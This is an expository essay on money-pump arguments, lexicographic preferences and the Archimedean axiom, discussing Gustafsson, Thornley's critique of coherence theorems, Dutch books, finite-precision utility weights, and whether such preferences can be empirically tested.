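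The theorem needs the tree to be finite. Suppose an exploiter offers an agent more and more money in an infinite series of trades, but anyone who accepts every trade must give it all back and pay a fee. Whatever finite number of trades the agent plans to accept, one more would be better, so there is no best plan. Agents who maximize expected utility face this difficulty just as lexicographic agents do. Gustafsson argues that foresight still protects them from having to accept every trade, although they cannot avoid passing up some sure gain.

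### The margin assumption

An agent with cyclic preferences could avoid the dean's money pump by refusing to pay for anything. *Money-Pump Arguments* rules this out with a principle called Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Under this principle, if an agent prefers X to Y, there is a version of X that is certainly worse in one dimension the agent cares about, and otherwise the same, which the agent still prefers to Y. The agent would therefore give up something to get X instead of Y. Despite its name, the principle does not concern small changes in probability, and it does not imply the Archimedean axiom.

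We can test the principle on the lexicographic order on the plane. Suppose we subtract a positive amount t from one attribute of the preferred option.

| Preferred option | Other option | Paying t from the first attribute | Paying t from the second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 5) | Still preferred if t < 1 | Still preferred for every t |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | Never still preferred | Still preferred if t < 1 |

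The margin assumption requires only one attribute that the agent can give up some of to get what it prefers, and under the lexicographic order the second attribute always works. The lexicographic order therefore satisfies the assumption even though it has no utility function, so the assumption cannot rule out such orders.

However, the choice of currency matters for exploitation. Suppose a car buyer puts money first and uses color only to break ties, but prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red. The buyer will not pay a cent for a better color, so an exploiter who deals only in money gets nothing, even though the buyer's preferences are cyclic. The exploiter would have to charge in something that the buyer ranks no higher than color. *On Money-Pump Arguments* raises a related worry, that money pumps rely on some totally ordered resource that the agent values.

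The principle fails if the second attribute can only be 0 or 1. The agent prefers (2, 1) to (2, 0), but lowering the second attribute of (2, 1) gives (2, 0), and lowering the first gives something worse than (2, 0). Gustafsson notes that this problem arises for agents who care only about discrete things, such as money in its smallest denomination. He suggests a weaker principle, in which the agent accepts some chance of the loss instead of a certain loss. By independence, a lottery between (2, 1) and (2, 0) is better than (2, 0), so the lexicographic agent satisfies the weaker principle too. The exploiter then collects the payment only with some probability, but still risks nothing.

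### Pumps for transitivity and independence

The dean's offers work against a cycle of strict preferences, but an agent can violate transitivity without having such a cycle. A coffee drinker like Fishburn's, for example, may prefer three lumps of sugar to one but be indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument therefore falls short of defending transitivity.

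Gustafsson turns them into a cycle by using gambles. Exactly one of three events will occur, and each has a positive probability.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Second gamble | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Third gamble | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

The first gamble is better than the second if event 1 occurs, and the drinker is indifferent between their results in the other two events. If an agent should prefer a gamble that is better in one event and at least as good in the others, the drinker should prefer the first gamble to the second. By the same reasoning, the drinker should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. The dean's series of offers then works on the three gambles.

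The pump for independence exploits an agent that disagrees with its own later choices. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. The agent holds a ticket that gives it a 2/3 chance of entering a coin toss for $3 million, so its overall chance of winning is 1/3. An exploiter announces that if the agent reaches the toss, he will offer it $1 million in place of the toss.

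The agent knows it would accept the later offer, which would turn the ticket into a 2/3 chance of $1 million. It prefers the original ticket, and by the margin assumption it will pay a small sum now to stop the exploiter from making that offer. It could have kept the ticket for free by declining both offers. An agent that satisfies independence is never in this position, because its later choice agrees with its earlier ranking.

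In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the argument for completeness does not rely on the other axioms, but the argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for the Archimedean axiom assumes all three. If the first three arguments succeed and there are finitely many outcomes, Hausner's theorem implies that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, with utilities that are vectors. Representing those utilities as single real numbers also requires the Archimedean axiom.

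### The pumps for the Archimedean axiom

Gustafsson offers what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for this axiom. He considers agents who give infinite priority to avoiding a bad outcome and agents who give infinite priority to reaching a good one.

The Lexi-Pessimist Pump applies to the first kind. By the margin assumption, the agent that accepts no risk of death for a second candy bar prefers two bars minus a cent to one bar, and therefore also to every lottery that gives two bars with some risk of death. If it holds such a lottery with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, it will pay a cent to remove the risk, and it will pay the same cent if the risk is a trillion times smaller.

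An agent that maximizes expected utility also pays to reduce risks, but it will pay less to remove a smaller risk. Suppose it will pay up to $10 million times the probability of death to remove a small risk of dying. It will then pay a cent to remove a risk above one in a billion, but not a smaller one.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump targets an agent who prefers any chance of some great good, such as eternal life, to any ordinary good, such as a holiday. By the mirror image of the margin assumption, the agent values an extra dollar less than the holiday. It therefore gives up the dollar for an arbitrarily small chance of eternal life. The exploiter gets a dollar and will almost certainly never have to deliver anything.

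Neither agent suffers a sure loss. The first avoids a real risk of death, and the second gets a real chance of eternal life. Gustafsson needs a further assumption to call these trades irrational, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. It forbids paying a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be what the agent would have had for free, minus the payment. He asks whether this is as plausible as the principle against sure losses, answers "Maybe not", and still finds it compelling.

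The limit principle is very close to the axiom it supports. In the candy case, the pump's outcomes are two bars, two bars minus a cent, and death. The Archimedean axiom requires that two bars with a small enough risk of death be better than two bars minus a cent. The limit principle requires the same thing, that the agent keep its cent when the risk is small enough. In the other case, both require that a dollar be better than a small enough chance of eternal life.

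So the pumps show that anyone who violates the axiom is willing to pay a fixed price for arbitrarily small changes in probability, but they do not derive the axiom from a weaker demand to avoid losses. The result may still persuade someone who had accepted infinite priority in the abstract without thinking about the price.

### The charge of fanaticism

Gustafsson considers the objection that, if an agent infinitely prefers one outcome, paying for a tiny chance of it is no clear sign of irrationality. He replies that such an agent should presumably be willing to pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small increase in its chance of the outcome, which "seems fanatic". In a footnote he concedes that infinite differences in preference may be what could justify such behavior. He concludes that his argument seems compelling if the agent has no rationally permitted infinite differences in its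 preferences, a condition that a defender of infinite priority denies.

The defender can also point out that the charge of fanaticism differs in kind from a money pump. A money pump shows that an agent does worse by its own standards, whatever those are, but an agent who gives up a fortune to lower its risk of death by one in a trillion does better by its own standards. Anyone who objects has to argue that it is wrong to care so much about death, and an argument meant to work for agents with any values cannot use that premise.

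The agent also would not necessarily be easy to exploit in practice. Bales considers a stranger who promises something of infinite value in return for £100. The agent has to ask whether the stranger is lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same goal elsewhere, as it plausibly could. Bales also gives an example in which infinite priority seems to follow naturally from ordinary values. An AI system that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would then accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of that outcome.

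Expected utility does not exclude fanaticism either. If an agent's utilities have no upper bound, then for any sum of money and any positive chance, there is a prize good enough that the agent would pay that sum for that chance of winning it. This agent demands a better prize when the chance is smaller, while the lexicographic agent pays for the same prize at any positive chance. Only a bound on utility prevents both kinds of behavior.

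But these replies do not remove the behavior. An agent that resists the stranger because it has better uses for its money will spend the money on those uses, and so will still give up every ordinary good for tiny changes in probability. The defender also has to accept that even the smallest risks count, because an agent that ignores them loses either infinite priority or independence. Suppose the agent accepts some positive risk of death for the second bar but refuses a larger one. If it satisfies independence, it accepts every risk below some threshold and refuses every risk above it. The priority is then no longer infinite, because the agent gives up some safety for candy. If it violates independence, for example by accepting a larger risk while refusing a smaller one, it is open to the pump for that axiom.

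Bales describes three ways to continue the argument about AI without a money pump for the Archimedean axiom. We might claim that capable systems will avoid paying fixed sums for tiny changes in probability, but he sees no reason to accept this without further argument. We might drop the axiom and predict only that AI systems will maximize vector-valued expected utility, although we may then be able to predict less about what they will do. Or we might keep the axiom, as long as we remember that it is a simplifying assumption.

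### Is there a coherence theorem?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the first premise of the coherence argument relies on theorems that do not exist. Some proponents cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and similar results by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, which derive expected utility from axioms about preferences and do not mention exploitation or loss. Others cite Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments, which concern degrees of belief, or the complete class theorem, which does concern avoidable losses but assumes completeness and transitivity. None of these results implies that an agent who does not maximize expected utility will choose a strategy that is worse by its own preferences.

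The theorem on planning backwards supports the stronger conclusion that the missing theorem cannot be proved, because the agent who accepts no risk of death is a counterexample.

Thornley's own criticism focuses on completeness. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it considers neither at least as good as the other. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain after one option is slightly improved. If an agent is indifferent between two careers, adding a dollar to one makes the agent prefer it, but an agent with a gap between them may still have no preference.

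Suppose an agent has a gap between careers A and B. Let A⁻ be career A with slightly lower pay. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but also has a gap between A⁻ and B. If it swaps A for B and then B for A⁻, it ends up in the same career with less pay, although neither swap goes against its preferences. However, nothing requires it to make either swap.

*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore describes a stronger pump, in which the agent starts with A and can accept at most one of four offers, in the order A⁻, A⁻⁻, B, B⁻:

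- At the last offer, the agent might either accept B⁻ or keep A, since it has no preference between them.
- At the third offer, declining might therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything better than B. A cautious agent accepts B.
- At the second offer, the agent might either accept A⁻⁻ or wait for B.
- At the first offer, declining might therefore lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and cannot lead to anything better than A⁻. A cautious agent accepts A⁻, although it could have kept A for free.

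Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After declining B, it will not accept B⁻, and after declining A⁻, it will not accept A⁻⁻. So it can safely decline all four offers and keep A. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

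Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because he thinks the rational status of a choice depends only on what can still happen. On his view, once B is no longer available, having turned it down is no reason to refuse B⁻. This may show that it is not irrational to accept B⁻, but the argument about AI assumes that a capable system would accept it. A system that can foresee the loss and has no preference between the two options can avoid the loss, without giving up anything it prefers, by remembering what it has turned down.

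Some critics replied that Thornley's dispute is partly about words, since informal statements of theorems often leave out assumptions, and that there are theorems connecting avoidable losses with expected utility if completeness is assumed. Others replied that an agent with a single gap is almost an expected utility maximizer, so the exception hardly matters. Thornley agreed about the single gap, but pointed out that agents can have any number of gaps and that those with many may behave quite differently. Schmeidler's theorem implies that, on a connected set of options, an agent with gaps and at least one strict preference must also violate one of the continuity conditions.

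### Where the real numbers come in

The results that connect losses with expected utility exclude the lexicographic agent by starting from real numbers. Adding completeness to the assumptions would not exclude it, because its preferences are complete.

Thornley criticizes Omohundro for neglecting continuity as well as completeness. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008) summarizes Omohundro's derivation in two steps. The first uses a money pump to rule out preference cycles. The second considers a lottery that gives A with probability α and B otherwise. If an agent values the lottery at more than αU(A) + (1 − α)U(B), a bookie can sell it the lottery, wait for the result, and buy back A or B for less, on average, than the agent paid.

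The second step of Smith's derivation uses numbers U(A) and U(B), the prices at which the agent will buy and sell, although Smith remarks that the derivation hardly depends on any axioms. The existence of these numbers does not follow from the absence of cycles. The lexicographic order on the plane has no cycles, yet no such numbers exist for it. Similarly, an agent who would pay any sum to reduce its risk of death cannot name a price for the reduction. The bookie also profits only on average, so Smith appeals to many repetitions and the law of large numbers, whereas a money pump guarantees a loss every time.

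One reply to Thornley contains a short theorem with the same starting point. Suppose a function gives the amount of money an agent would pay to move from any state of the world to any other, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid. If no round trip costs the agent money, and it would pay to move from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, then it would have to be paid to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every move has a price. If money ranks below safety, there is no largest sum the agent would pay for safety. If money ranks above color, the agent pays 0 for every change of color, so the prices leave out its preferences about color.

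Dutch book arguments start from prices too. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it will not. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it does not, so it spends $1.20 to get $1. The argument assumes that each ticket has a fair price, a real number of dollars at which the agent would either buy or sell it, and concludes that these prices must obey the laws of probability.

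This conclusion restricts the agent's beliefs but not its ranking of outcomes. The assumption of a fair price also hides some preferences. If an agent considers an event possible but infinitely unlikely, it might prefer having a ticket on that event to having no ticket, but refuse to pay any positive sum for it. Its price for the ticket is 0, the same as for a ticket on an impossible event.

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, assumes that each policy has a real-valued loss in each possible state of the world. Suppose it may or may not rain, and the losses are as follows.

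| Policy | Loss if it rains | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Take nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Take a heavy coat | 3 | 0.8 |

Tossing a fair coin to choose between the umbrella and nothing gives an expected loss of 2.5 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't. These losses are lower than the coat's in both states, so taking the coat is dominated. Taking the umbrella minimizes expected loss if the probability of rain is at least 1/4, and taking nothing does if it is at most 1/4. The general theorem is that if there are finitely many states and the agent can randomize, every undominated policy minimizes expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

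The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its losses in each state. The points the agent can reach by randomizing form a convex set. The points better than a given undominated policy in every state form another convex set, which shares no points with the first. With two states, some line separates the two sets, and its slope gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

The theorem derives probabilities from losses that are already real numbers. If there is just one possible state, it implies only that an undominated policy has the smallest loss. Suppose instead that a loss is a pair, with the chance of death first and the amount of discomfort second, and that the agent compares pairs lexicographically. If the agent always picks the smallest loss, it is still undominated, but no real-valued loss function ranks all the pairs as the agent does.

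## Whether the missing utility function matters for a finite agent

People and machines can distinguish only finitely many options. A scale has a smallest division, and a computer stores each quantity in a fixed number of bits. Every preference order on finitely many options has a utility function, by the theorem for countable sets. One could therefore object that the lexicographic order on the plane describes no real agent.

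Much of this objection is right. The proof for the plane needs uncountably many values of the first attribute, and no agent registers that many. With lotteries, a finite agent has a further advantage over one who uses all rational probabilities. If its probabilities are all multiples of one millionth, the weights calculated below give its lexicographic preferences an expected utility function. But the weights can be enormous, and they depend on how finely the agent distinguishes its options.

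### The weight that copies a priority

Suppose a runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.01 and b is any number from 0 to 100. Then M·a + b ranks the options (a, b) lexicographically exactly when M > 10,000. If two options differ in a, the better one is ahead by at least 0.01 in a and behind by at most 100 in b, so its score is higher by at least 0.01·M − 100, which is positive when M > 10,000. If M = 10,000, the options (0.01, 0) and (0, 100) both score 100, although the first is better, and any smaller M gives the first a lower score.

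In general, the weight M on a must exceed the range of b divided by the smallest step in a. Changing the units does not avoid this, because a + b/M gives the same ranking with a tiny weight on b instead of a huge weight on a.

We compare lotteries by expected value, so the smallest probability step matters too. If probabilities come in steps of one in a million, a lottery that gives (0.01, 0) with probability one in a million and (0, 0) otherwise has an expected value of a of only 10⁻⁸. The lexicographic agent still prefers this lottery to (0, 100) for certain, so M must exceed 100/10⁻⁸, or ten billion.

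| Options | Smallest difference in a | M must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, a in steps of 0.01 | 10⁻² | 10,000 |
| Certain, a in steps of 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000,000 |
| Lotteries, a in steps of 0.01, chances in millionths | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| The same lotteries in two stages | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |

The last row allows for lotteries whose prizes are lottery tickets. Two stages, each with a one-in-a-million chance, give a combined chance of 10⁻¹², and each further stage multiplies the required weight by another million. If the number of stages an agent may face has no upper limit, no finite weight is enough.

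According to *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018), the standard choice for m objectives is to give the i-th the weight Bᵐ⁻ⁱ, where B is a sufficiently large constant. For ten attributes that are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a whole-number B must be at least 101, so the largest weight is at least 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸. The paper used B = 2, which gave lexicographic solutions on the test problems it solved in the time allowed, but 2 is not always large enough. If smaller values are better, (10, 10) is lexicographically better than (11, 7), but with weights 2 and 1 the sums are 30 and 29, so the weighted sum favors (11, 7).

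An agent that only needs to find the best available option may need only a smaller M, but how large M must be then depends on the problem. Suppose a runs from 0 to 1 and b can be anything from 0 to K(1 − a). The lexicographic optimum is (1, 0), which scores M, while (0, K) scores K, so M must exceed K. For some problems no M is large enough. If the options are the points of the quarter-disc where a and b are at least 0 and a² + b² ≤ 1, the lexicographic optimum is again (1, 0), but Ma + b is largest at the point in the direction (M, 1), where b is always positive. For M = 1,000, that point is about (0.9999995, 0.001).

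Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev study lexicographic problems with linear objectives and constraints. They note that finding weights that guarantee the right solution can take a long time, and propose infinitesimal weights instead, as in a + εb.

### Where 64-bit arithmetic loses the second attribute

Computers usually store real numbers in a 64-bit format with 53 significant binary digits. In this format they can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ = 9,007,199,254,740,992 exactly, but they round 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. If M·a equals 2⁵³, options with b = 0 and b = 1 get the same score.

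Smaller weights already lose information. With chances in millionths and a = 100, the sum is above 10¹², where neighboring 64-bit numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If b also comes in steps of 0.01, the expected values of b for two lotteries can differ by as little as 10⁻⁸, which is often too small to change the sum. With two-stage lotteries, the sum is above 10¹⁸, where neighboring numbers are 128 apart. Adding any b below 64 then leaves the sum unchanged, and adding any b above 64 raises it by 128.

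No 64-bit utility can represent the lexicographic agent's preferences, whatever formula it uses. If probabilities are multiples of one millionth and both attributes are multiples of 0.01, each expected value can be any multiple of 10⁻⁸ from 0 to 100. That gives more than 10²⁰ pairs of expected values, and each pair needs its own utility because the agent is never indifferent between two different pairs. But 64 bits can encode only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different numbers.

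A computer can represent a lexicographic order on pairs of 64-bit numbers by storing both numbers, comparing the first ones, and looking at the second ones only when the first are equal. Commercial optimization software offers a similar method. Gurobi's *Working With Multiple Objectives* describes a "blended" approach, which adds weighted objectives together, and a "hierarchical" one, which treats them in order of priority. It advises against very large weights in the blended approach because they can cause numerical difficulties. So even when a real-valued utility exists, computing with the vector may be more practical.

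### Second attributes that decide nothing

If the first attributes of two options are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the probability of a tie is zero, so the second attribute has no chance of deciding between them. If the agent records uniform draws in steps of 0.01, the probability of a tie is about one in a hundred, and in steps of one millionth, about one in a million. Making the steps ten times finer therefore makes the second attribute matter about a tenth as often, and multiplies by about ten the weight the first attribute needs for a weighted sum to reproduce its priority.

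Weighted sums rarely produce ties either. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that, for almost every choice of weights, all the options that maximize or minimize the weighted sum have the same value on every objective. But the second attribute can still affect the choice without a tie, because it is part of the sum.

Rounding errors can also break ties that should exist. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. If a lexicographic agent calculates option A's first attribute as 0.1 + 0.2 and reads option B's as 0.3, it prefers A, however much worse A's second attribute is.

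Some ties on the first attribute have a systematic cause. For example, two pills with the same ingredients but different colors give a patient the same chance of survival, so a patient who puts survival first can still choose by color. Such ties are harder to find when an agent decides how to spend time or money, because it could almost always spend a little more on the first attribute.

### Rounding and thresholds

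We can give the second attribute a larger role by treating small differences in the first as ties. One way is to round the first attribute, for example to the nearest 0.01, before comparing. The resulting order is complete and transitive, and it has a utility function because the rounded attribute has only countably many values. However, the boundaries are arbitrary. The values 0.4951 and 0.5049 both round to 0.50, so the agent ignores a difference of 0.0098. But 0.5051 rounds to 0.51, so the agent gives absolute priority to the difference of 0.0002 between 0.5049 and 0.5051.

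It may seem more natural to ignore any difference below some threshold, wherever it falls, but this can produce a cycle like the one in the dean's money pump. Suppose an agent ignores differences of less than 1 in the first attribute and chooses among three options:

- x = (0, 2)
- y = (0.6, 1)
- z = (1.2, 0)

The agent prefers x to y and y to z, because in both pairs the first attributes differ by only 0.6, so the second attribute decides. But it prefers z to x, because their first attributes differ by 1.2. No utility function can represent this cycle, even with only three options.

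*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a similar example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. The drinker prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same, but prefers three lumps to one.

This example also weakens the objection about finite agents. Finite powers of discrimination guarantee a utility function if they sort the options into finitely many classes, as rounding does. But if they work like the drinker's sense of taste, the preferences may not even be transitive.

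A third method measures the slack from the best available option. FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions* describes a procedure that finds the best value of the most important objective, requires later solutions to stay within a fixed amount or percentage of it, and then optimizes the next objective. With a slack of 1, the procedure chooses y from x, y and z, because only y and z are close enough to the best first attribute, 1.2, and y has the better second attribute. If z is no longer available, the best first attribute is 0.6, so x is close enough and the procedure chooses x. Removing an option that the agent did not choose changes its choice between the other two, which cannot happen if it picks the best option by a fixed preference order without ties.

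The agent can also set a target for the first attribute and ignore any excess above it. The resulting preferences are transitive, and the second attribute decides whenever both options reach the target. But preferences below the target are still lexicographic, so no utility function exists if the attributes can be any real numbers. If the agent considers only whether an option reaches the target, the first attribute is reduced to two values and a utility function exists.

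| Treatment of the first attribute | Second attribute decides | Transitive | Utility function for real-valued attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | At exact ties | Yes | None |
| Round to a grid | Within a grid step | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore differences below a threshold | When the values are close | No | None |
| Ignore any excess over a target | At exact ties, or if both reach the target | Yes | None |
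| Ask only whether it reaches the target | If both reach it or neither does | Yes | Yes |

### What a finite record of choices can show

Suppose we watch a lexicographic agent choose between options whose first attributes are multiples of 0.01. The function 20,000·a + b reproduces every choice. We could test this function by offering the agent (0.001, 0) and (0, 100), which the function scores 20 and 100. The agent would pick (0.001, 0), but we could then raise the weight on a to 200,000 and explain this choice as well. We can find a weight that fits any finite record of the agent's choices between pairs, but no single weight fits every possible record.

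Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, proves a more general result about first-order theories of preference, whose axioms generalize about options but not about sets of options. If such a theory allows a finite set of observations, it still allows them when we also require the ranking to have a countable order-dense subset. Observations that fit the theory occur in some ranking that satisfies it. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, that ranking has a countable part that contains the observed options and satisfies the same first-order sentences. Because this part is countable, it meets the extra requirement.

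Transitivity is different, because three choices can refute it. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2014), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, define a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it. They show that axioms ruling out certain combinations of observations capture this content. For the claim that an agent has a utility function, these axioms rule out cycles but do not require order-density.

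A single choice of (0, 100) over (0.01, 0) shows that an agent does not have the lexicographic order, but no finite number of choices can show that it does. Knoblauch cites a 1990 study by Jensen that tested whether people's decisions about having children are lexicographic, with security in old age as the main factor. Such a study can rule out a lexicographic order by finding trade-offs, but if it finds none, people may still be willing to trade at a rate too high for its data to detect.

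The Archimedean axioms used in the theory of measurement have the same asymmetry. For lengths, the axiom states that enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will exceed any longer rod. However many copies have fallen short, more might be enough, so Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call the condition "not directly testable", unlike the requirement that two joined rods have the same length in either order. Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, proves that such an axiom does not follow from the first-order axioms of measurement in any interesting case. If those axioms allow systems in which the number of copies needed is arbitrarily large, they also allow one in which no number is enough.

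A finite record of choices cannot refute continuity alone, but it can refute continuity combined with convexity. A preference order is convex if, for every option x, any mixture of two options that are at least as good as x is also at least as good as x. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes two choices from budget sets that fit a convex preference order in which more is always better, but no such order that is also continuous.

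A single choice by a lexicographic agent can show that its preferences are not continuous, convex and increasing in both attributes all at once. Suppose they were, and the agent picked (1, 0) from the quarter-disc. Then (1, 1) is better than (1, 0), and by continuity so is (1 − ε, 1) for some small ε > 0. By convexity, (1 − tε, t) is at least as good as (1, 0) for every t between 0 and 1. For small t > 0 this point lies strictly inside the quarter-disc, so a point with slightly more of both attributes was also available. That point is better than (1, 0), so the agent would not have picked (1, 0).

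This test requires a menu with infinitely many options and an exact measurement of the choice. An agent who maximizes 1,000·a + b picks a point about 0.001 away from the lexicographic agent's choice of (1, 0), so an observer with a measurement error of 0.01 could not tell the two agents apart.

### A harmless idealization or a claim about trade-offs

Dale quotes the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa's argument that the order-density axiom has no empirical content and that we assume it only so that we can use a certain mathematical model. Dale agrees that the axiom is empirically harmless, since adding it to a first-order theory of preference does not change what we could observe. The real number line is also an idealization. If we let quantities vary continuously only because that makes the calculations easier, it seems reasonable to assume continuous preferences for the same reason.

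But continuity matters when economists use preferences to predict choices they have not observed. *Preference Identification* (2018) gives conditions under which continuity "defines" an agent's preferences over all options, given its choices over a countable set of them. A lemma in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) shows how this works. Suppose two continuous preference orders agree on a countable set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every option. If one order ranked x strictly above y and the other ranked x strictly below y, then by continuity they would also disagree about every pair sufficiently close to x and y. Some of those pairs are in the countable set, where the orders agree, so this is a contradiction. Continuity therefore lets us infer preferences about options nobody has tested. If the agent is lexicographic, the inference can go wrong, because no continuous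 preference order agrees with the agent on all points with rational coordinates.

Continuity also implies a condition that people can consider directly. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, relate continuity to solvability, which says that if changing one attribute can make an option either better or worse than x, some amount in between makes it exactly as good as x. The lexicographic order violates this condition. The option (1/2, 1) is better than (1/3, 0), and (0, 1) is worse, but no option (c, 1) is exactly as good as (1/3, 0). They quote Köbberling and Wakker's view that solvability is the primary empirical meaning of continuity, and that its further implications for finite data are "not clearly identified". They also quote Luce and Narens, who once thought that weakening solvability was largely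 a technical matter but later concluded that it was not.

A person asked how much of one good would make up for losing some of another can intelligibly answer "no amount." Knoblauch reports the argument that a reasonable individual cannot have lexicographic preferences because reasonable preferences should have a utility function. This argument is circular, since whether preferences should have a utility function is the question at issue. Knoblauch adds that the argument does not apply to groups, whose preferences can be lexicographic even if each member has a utility function and the group decides by a reasonable procedure such as voting.

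For a finite agent, maximizing a utility function and comparing pairs lexicographically can lead to different choices when its options become finer. Suppose an agent with chances in millionths maximizes the expected value of M·a + b with M = 2 × 10¹⁰, which reproduces the lexicographic order exactly. If it later learns to distinguish chances of one in a billion, the smallest difference in the expected value of a adds 0.2 to its score. The agent then gives up that difference for any gain in b greater than 0.2, while an agent that compares pairs still refuses.
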